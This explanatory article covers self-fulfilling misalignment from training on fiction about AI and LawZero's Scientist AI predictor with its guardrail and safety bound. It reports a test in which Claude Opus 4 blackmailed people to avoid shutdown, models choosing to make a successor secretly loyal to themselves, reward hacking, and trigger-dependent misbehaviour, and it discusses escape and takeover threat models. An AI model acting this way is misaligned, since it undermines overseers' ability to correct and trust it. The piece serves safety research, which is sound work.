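The character a chatbot has to predict is usually an AI assistant. The chatbot's training text contains decades of fiction and research about AIs that deceive people and resist being switched off. In 2025 Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, suggested that such text could teach models to behave the same way, an effect known as self-fulfilling misalignment. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* reports that he called the idea "pretty hypothetical" but thought the mechanism was probably real. In a harmless example from the article, researchers trained a model on statements that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German and that a company called Latent AI makes Pangolin. When they told the model that it was Latent's AI, it answered in German.

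Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test of the hypothesis in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One model learned from ordinary text, mostly from the web, and another from that text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two learned from the ordinary text plus about 1% of invented documents, which showed AIs behaving badly for one model and well for the other when the stakes were high.

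The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of scenarios with two options. In one, the AI was designing its successor and could secretly make the new system loyal to itself. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful option:

| Training text | Scenarios covered by the invented documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
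| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad AI behavior added | 51% | 40% |
| Good AI behavior added | 9% | 6% |

Removing text about AI made the models choose the harmful option less often, as Turner's hypothesis predicts. Adding documents about bad behavior had only a small effect, which did not extend to the other scenarios. However, random guessing would give 50%, so the highest figures may partly reflect small models that were unsure what to choose. The effect of the good examples is much too large for guessing to explain.

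All four models then went through the same further training, which included safety examples. When told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the harmful option 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model that had seen good examples. The model that had seen extra bad behavior now did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that later training may correct bad behavior more easily if the model has already learned to represent it clearly.

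Adding good examples only near the end of the initial training also worked, and the examples lowered average scores on ability tests by just 2 to 4 percentage points. But the study trained only one model of each kind, and none went through the reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks that commercial models now receive. Choosing between two written options is also much easier than carrying out a plan.

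In a 2025 test, Anthropic's commercial model Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down. Anthropic now thinks the main cause was internet text in the model's training data that portrays AI as evil and intent on surviving, according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026). Anthropic's later training had made the behavior neither worse nor better, and showing Claude examples of good behavior was not enough to fix it. Teaching Claude why such misbehavior is wrong worked best, according to a statement quoted in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*.

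Finn (2026), in *Better Bedtime Stories for AI*, quotes Anthropic's explanation that Claude treated an unfamiliar prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what its earliest training text suggested an AI would do. The Next Web (2026) pointed out that, on this account, the model could produce the blackmail without having a goal, just by continuing a familiar plot. The explanation is plausible, but the most direct test, training another Claude without such stories in its training text, would be very expensive.

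### How much later training changes

Critics of the takeover scenario *AI 2027* warned that such stories might come true by entering the training data. The forecasters who wrote the scenario are the best-known sceptics of this idea. AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that later training shapes a model's behavior much more than the original text does. Claude, for example, was trained on plenty of text about the Terminator but mostly behaves like a helpful assistant. It also seems to share Anthropic's interest in animal rights, which most writers on the internet do not.

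The group also cites a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic trained Claude on invented documents. Some described Claude as constantly exploiting flaws in how its work is scored, and others described it as never doing so. Training on the first set made Claude exploit such flaws more often, but later training that addressed its behavior removed most of the effect. The group expects reinforcement learning to take up a growing share of training, so it worries more about the goals that reinforcement learning might create. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) gives a different reason for scepticism, arguing that these stories reveal more about people than about language models.

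Removing stories about AI from the training data might not remove the behavior either, because a model can also learn about self-preservation from stories about people. Researchers traced which training passages had most influenced a model's statement that it would rather not be shut down. The top passage featured HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and the second was about a man in the desert facing a snake.

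The sceptics are probably right about everyday use, which later training covers thoroughly, but their case is weaker for unusual situations. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites an Anthropic study in which standard safety training made a model behave well in chats, but the model still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. The paper also reports Hubinger's concern that the problem could become much worse once models classify themselves as superhuman AIs, because the training text describes those far more negatively than ordinary assistants.

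### A danger that depends on the question

Unlike an inner optimizer, which would bring the same goal to every question, an imitated character can disappear when the question changes. The same predictor might continue a soup recipe as a cook and a brilliant alignment paper as a hostile AI, so good answers about soup are little evidence that the paper can be trusted. Zershaaneh Qureshi summarizes an extreme example of prompt-dependent behavior found by Owain Evans and colleagues, who trained a model on a mixture of normal recipes and harmful seafood recipes. The model generally behaved normally, but it misbehaved whenever a prompt mentioned the sea, even when the subject had nothing to do with food.

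Engineers could use this difference to investigate a suspicious answer by requesting the same paper several times, attributed in turn to a human team, a trustworthy AI and no one in particular. If the harmful advice appears only under some attributions, imitation is the more likely cause. If it appears under all of them, the cause may be a goal inside the model, although the attribution might also have no effect because the paper seems too good for a human to have written.

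If the model imitates a different character for each question, those characters would often push the world in different directions, which makes a takeover less likely. But the hardest questions could all lead the model to imitate the same kind of superhuman AI, and people would be least able to check those answers. A wrapper that calls the model repeatedly can also keep one character going for a long time, because each step adds the character's earlier words to the prompt and so makes the same character the most likely author of the next step.

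## Scientist AI, a predictor trained to have no stake in the outcome

A language model can imitate a dangerous AI because its training rewards it for continuing a text as the author would. LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's research organization, hopes to avoid this with a model that estimates whether statements are true. Bengio's group proposed the design, called Scientist AI, in the 2025 paper *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. In July 2026, Bengio and colleagues described it in much more detail and argued mathematically that training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous model. They call its central predictor disinterested because nothing in its training gives it a stake in what happens after it answers.

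### Separating claims from facts

Most text records what people chose to say, which may be false or self-serving. LawZero would therefore rewrite the text before training on it, a step called contextualization. For example, the claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward would become a record that this claim appeared in the Flat Earth Society's FAQ in 2025, which is true even though the claim is false. Only direct measurements, results of computations and proven statements would enter the data as plain facts.

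Fornasiere and colleagues imagine someone flooding the internet with claims that the Earth is flat. An ordinary language model trained on this text would become more likely to repeat them. A model trained on the rewritten text would mainly learn more about the people who make such claims.

The predictor then has to infer whether each claim is true. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a laptop runs for 20 hours on one charge. The chance that its maker advertises 20 hours is 90% if this is true and 60% if it is false, so the advertisement raises the probability only to 60%. Suppose an independent reviewer also reports 20 hours, and the chance of that report is 80% if the claim is true and 10% if it is false. The probability then rises to 92%. A text predictor asked to continue the advertisement would just write "20 hours".

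The ideal answer to any question is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from the data and a set of starting assumptions that favor simple explanations. Nobody could calculate it exactly for every statement, so LawZero would train a neural network to approximate it. In LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, for example, the predictor gives a probability of 0.05 that it will rain in Montreal on January 1, 2030. LawZero calls such an answer honest, even if it is wrong, as long as it depends only on the evidence and not on any effects the answer might have.

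### The generator and the wrapper

For harder questions, a separate generator proposes possible explanations and the predictor estimates how likely each one is. Suppose someone asks whether the laptop's maker will recall it this year, and the generator proposes that the battery overheats. The predictor gives this a 20% probability, and puts the chance of a recall at 70% if the battery overheats and 5% if it doesn't. The overall chance of a recall is then 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 18%. The user can see the explanation as well as the number.

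The generator is allowed to propose misleading explanations because the predictor scores each one, much as a proof checker can check proofs from an untrusted AI. But a proof checker applies fixed rules, while the predictor is a trained network that could be wrong. Whenever a source makes a claim, the generator must include the possibility that the claim is true among the explanations, so the predictor has to assess the claim itself and not just the person making it.

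A wrapper then screens the answer. It queries the predictor for the probability of a specified harm if the user receives the answer and if the user doesn't. If releasing the answer would raise the log-odds of harm (the natural logarithm of the odds) by a set threshold or more, the wrapper returns "no prediction" instead.

In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, and a 30% chance that revealing this figure would lead to harm. The wrapper around the predictor therefore withholds the answer. If the chance of harm without an answer were 1%, releasing it would multiply the odds of harm by about 42.

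LawZero also wants to use the predictor as a guardrail for other companies' agents. It would estimate whether an agent's next action would cause harm, and the wrapper would block the action if the risk was too high.

### What consequence-invariance forbids

LawZero's central requirement for training is consequence-invariance, which means that the real-world effects of a model's answers never influence which model training produces. This rules out several common practices:

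- Developers may not reward answers because users or paid raters like them.
- They may not reward the predictor for completing tasks in the world.
- They may not choose between saved versions of the predictor by how accurate their published forecasts turned out to be.
- They may not train it to improve its own expected future performance, as a system that plans ahead would.

The ban on comparing published forecasts is there because choosing the version with the best record would favor forecasters that influence the outcome. In the earlier share-price example, a forecaster that always announced 0% had a better record than an honest one because its forecasts calmed investors.

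The predictor may still learn to forecast the consequences of its own answers. Developers may also record what happened after a release and add this to a later model's training data, so answers can affect that data even though no model is rewarded for what its successors learn.

Bengio and colleagues also define consequence-invariance formally, using symmetry. If two possible futures are equally likely under the starting assumptions, swapping them must not change how training works. In their example, a number starts at zero and moves up or down by one at each step. If the predictor announces a chance between 25% and 75% that the number will go up, that becomes the true chance. Every announcement in this range is accurate, so a predictor with a hidden preference for 10 could push the number toward 10 by announcing 75% whenever it was below 10 and 25% whenever it was above.

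A predictor that respected the symmetry would have to treat 5 and −5 as mirror images, so if it announced 75% at 5, it would have to announce 25% at −5. It therefore couldn't push the number toward 10 from both places. It could still hold the number near zero, because zero is its own mirror image. The symmetry protects only against goals that it would change.

LawZero requires the training process to have this symmetry, but not every predictor produced during training, because a half-trained predictor will almost certainly violate it. Outsiders would find the requirement hard to check. Bengio and colleagues haven't established exactly how the formal definition relates to the informal ban on rewarding consequences.

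### Who chooses between self-fulfilling forecasts

A counterfactual oracle avoids self-fulfilling forecasts by predicting what would happen if nobody read its answer. Scientist AI would instead predict what happens when people do read it, treating each release as an intervention (an outside change to the world). During training, the predictor would answer questions such as "If the released forecast were 25%, how likely would a crash be?" It gains nothing from any particular forecast being released. The wrapper compares the answers and, in the share-price example, releases 25% because it is the only forecast that would still be correct after investors read it.

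If there are several such fixed points, the wrapper chooses between them by a written rule that people can audit. In the bank-run example, a rule to minimize harm would select the 10% forecast. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that the rule could instead ignore consequences, for instance by selecting the least definite forecast about the future. Either way, whoever writes the rule has some power over whether the bank fails.

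If there is no fixed point, the wrapper can release the forecast that comes closest to being one. In the earlier intensive-care example, that forecast is exactly 70%, just too low to trigger the extra care. The guardrail might not help, because if the hospital gave no extra care without a forecast, withholding the forecast would leave the patients just as badly off. Somebody would have to notice the problem and write a better rule.

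The design also depends on getting accurate answers about forecasts that nobody releases, and Fornasiere and colleagues call this an open problem. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small artificial settings where forecasts affect events and adding the results to the training data.

### The safety bound

The July 2026 paper's main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. The designers first name a harmful event, such as an AI system escaping human oversight, and set a limit on how much the system may raise its log-odds over the whole time people use it. A predictor is dangerous if it would exceed this limit even with the guardrail switched on. At every step of training,

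chance that the predictor is dangerous ≤ *C*_bad × *R*_shell.

Bengio and colleagues define the two factors by sorting all possible predictors into bands, so that those within each band have nearly the same training error. *R*_shell is the share of dangerous predictors in the worst band when the network's weights are still random. *C*_bad is the largest factor by which training can increase the dangerous share within any band.

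Suppose at most one in a trillion predictors in any band is dangerous at first, and training makes them at most 1,000 times more common. The chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is then at most one in a billion. If training could make them a trillion times more common, the upper bound would be 100%.

The proof is short. After training, the dangerous share in each band is at most *C*_bad times its original value, which was at most *R*_shell. The overall chance is an average over the bands, so it can't be higher than *C*_bad × *R*_shell. Showing that this product is small is harder, and Bengio and colleagues say that neither factor can be computed directly in practice.

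### Why dangerous errors might be rare

The argument that *R*_shell is small applies to harms that require many coordinated mistakes. Bengio and colleagues imagine a predictor that guards a mental-health chatbot. It would have to approve 100 bad replies to each of 100 users to cause severe harm. If 1% of the predictors in a band would make any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that would make all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

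The theorem doesn't assume independence, but without it we can infer little about *R*_shell from this figure. A single fault could cause all 10,000 mistakes. For example, a predictor that had never learned how a chatbot's replies affect people would estimate the same risk whether or not the chatbot sent a reply, so the guardrail would approve everything. If one predictor in 1,000 had this fault, the dangerous share could be one in 1,000.

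Bengio and colleagues require safety questions to make up a minimum share of the training, so a fault like this would raise the training error and should become less common. They concede that dangerous predictors may not be rare if harmful errors are among the most common ways for predictors in the same band to differ. Their argument is strongest for harms that need many unrelated mistakes and much weaker for harms that could follow from a single misunderstanding.

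### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem measures danger by the ideal Bayesian answer rather than by what is true, so even a perfect predictor will miss a hazard if the data contain no evidence of it. LawZero also assumes that nobody has chosen the data or starting assumptions to steer the result, and that the designers have specified the right harms.

The theorem doesn't establish that even an ideal predictor would be safe behind the guardrail. The guardrail checks answers one at a time, so small risks can add up. If each of 1,000 answers raises the odds of harm by 1%, together they multiply the odds by about 21,000, although a typical threshold might not stop any of them. Bengio and colleagues say that a real system would need some way to limit the total risk, such as a risk budget.

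The bound also doesn't cover deliberate misuse, mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, agents that people build around the predictor, or several predictors that influence one another. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, likewise calls the result a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

### Whether rarity survives training

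Networks with a given trait can be rare among random networks but common after training. Hardly any random network can translate French, but training reliably produces networks that can. LawZero replies that training rewards good translation, whereas consequence-invariant training never rewards danger. Dangerous predictors could become more common only if danger happened to correlate with something that training does reward.

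The obvious candidate is an inner optimizer, since training may favor internal search because it improves accuracy, even if the search has its own goal. Bengio and colleagues reply that a predictor with such a goal could cause harm only by making a coordinated set of mistakes, which training would penalize. This is a good reason to expect *C*_bad to be far smaller than under training that rewarded influence, but it doesn't show how small.

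Experiments could more easily refute the claim than confirm it. Researchers could train many predictors and search for dangerous ones at each level of error. Finding several would show that the factors are not small. But if they trained 100 and found none, they could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 3% of such predictors are dangerous. Confirming a rate below one in a billion this way would take about three billion predictors.

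Bengio and colleagues offer a fallback argument for readers who doubt that *C*_bad is small. With enough computing power, the predictor should approach the ideal answer, so if the ideal predictor is safe, the trained one will be safe in the limit. But this doesn't guarantee that a model will be safe after any particular amount of training.

### Beliefs that don't reach the answer

A model might contain accurate information and still not report it. Getting the model to report what it knows is called the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, illustrate it with an AI that answers questions about weather reports. Its developers can check its answers about temperature, rain and wind, but no instrument recorded whether the sun was shining. Asked about the sun, an honest system would give its own best estimate,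 while another might give whatever answer the developers would judge to be true. Both could score perfectly on every question the developers can check.

Friedl and colleagues proved that no training method based only on feedback about a system's behavior can guarantee that the system will be honest, even if the feedback is always correct. They say their results also apply to non-agentic systems such as Scientist AI.

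This is consistent with LawZero's bound, which claims only a low probability of danger. But it does identify a way for the predictor to go wrong. When asked whether a drug is safe, it might answer a slightly different question, such as whether experts would call the drug safe. Bengio and colleagues reply that the predictor has to use words consistently across measurements, translations, paraphrases and contradictory claims, so the wrong meaning should fit the data less well.

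That works best in fields such as medicine, where measurements have often proved experts wrong. It is less reassuring for questions such as whether a new AI system has a hidden goal, because few records show the right answer.

LawZero also replies that the generator has to state its explanations in ordinary language, and that the predictor's probabilities for them feed directly into the answer. A false explanation would therefore tend to conflict with the predictor's other estimates, and training penalizes such conflicts. But the predictor can answer easy questions without an explanation. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that some of what a network represents may never appear in words, and that they have only partly solved the problem.

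### Agents built on a predictor

People want agents, and an honest predictor would make them easier to build. In an April 2026 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, Bengio said that a program wrapped around the predictor could use it to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve the user's goal and how likely it is to meet a safety goal, then select an action based on those estimates. Bengio believes that similar mathematics can guarantee the safety of such an agent, and LawZero is working on this, but the July theorem doesn't cover agents.

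An agent's search could also make the predictor's isolated mistakes matter more. Suppose the predictor wrongly approves one harmful plan in 10,000. If an agent considers a million harmful plans, about 100 will pass the safety check, and the agent may choose one of them if it seems to need fewer resources than the safe plans. The predictor would make these errors without any hidden goal, and the theorem does not cover such errors.

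*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post, raises an older worry about planning tools, that Scientist AI, if asked how to cure cancer, might propose steps that include building an agent. The predictor only assigns probabilities, so the plan would have to come from the generator or the user, and the guardrail would check it before release. But Bengio told Wiblin that someone who wanted AI to replace humanity could simply remove the guardrail. He also now thinks a small group using AI to seize power is more likely than people losing control of AI by accident.

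Even with the guardrail in place, the wrapper may have no information about who is asking. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) considers an AI whose advice is available to both an attacker and a defender. It proves that, for a broad class of contests in which one side's gain is the other's loss, advice that always lets the defender find their best strategy also lets the attacker find theirs. The proof assumes the attacker is at least as good at calculating as the defender.

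In one of the paper's simpler examples, a treasure is hidden in one of two places, and an attacker and a defender each search one. If they search different places, the one who finds the treasure keeps it. If they search the same place, they split it, even if that place is the wrong one. Without advice, each gets half on average. If the AI tells only the defender where to look, the defender's average share rises to three-quarters. If it tells both, each gets half again.

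LawZero's guardrail faces the same trade-off. If it withholds the toxin answer, a hospital toxicologist can't get it either. A more accurate predictor wouldn't solve this, because a poisoner can ask the same question. Checking who the users are would help, and Fornasiere and colleagues expect that access to Scientist AI will have to be restricted. Careful withholding can sometimes work too. Mattsson and colleagues describe a contest in which revealing only some facts helps the defender as much as possible without helping the attacker.

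### Accuracy, cost and progress

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* also argues that a system that can't experiment will be worse at science, because observations alone often can't show what causes what. LawZero's data would include results from experiments people have already run, which answers part of this objection. But suppose two theories fit all the existing data equally well, and one gives a new drug a 90% chance of working while the other gives it 10%. The predictor would answer 50% and do nothing to find out more. People, or an agent built around the predictor, would have to run the trial.

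LawZero argues that safety need not reduce accuracy, because the same training supports both. Bengio and colleagues show how a system that closely approximated the ideal answer could, in principle, recover everything an ordinary language model predicts, but not that existing training methods can produce such a system. Their guarantees of accuracy also assume ever more data and computing power.

Bengio told Wiblin that the design could reuse most existing techniques and data and need not cost more than current methods. Wiblin doubted that it would also be more capable, because AI companies would then presumably be investing in it. Bengio replied that the mathematics was still unpublished and that competition kept the companies focused on small improvements to what they already had. He responded to the worry that Scientist AI might arrive too late by saying that the stakes justify trying even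 without a guarantee of success.

The July paper contains proofs and arguments, not results from a trained system. It lists requirements for contextualization but gives no finished method for rewriting the text. Bengio and colleagues would not start the real predictor from an existing language model, which may already have learned to imitate people's goals. They do suggest retraining such a model on rewritten data as a cheaper test of whether the approach improves safety and reasoning. Later in July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating the system's main parts.

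In February, the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) named LawZero's work as a possible area for cooperation between the two countries. As of April, LawZero had raised only about $35 million, all from philanthropy. In September, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany would provide up to 300 million Canadian dollars. The funding will help set up an office in Berlin and a partnership for computing power in Canada, as Soltys (2026) reports in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. This is enough for serious experiments, but training a Scientist AI to compete with the leading companies' models would cost billions.
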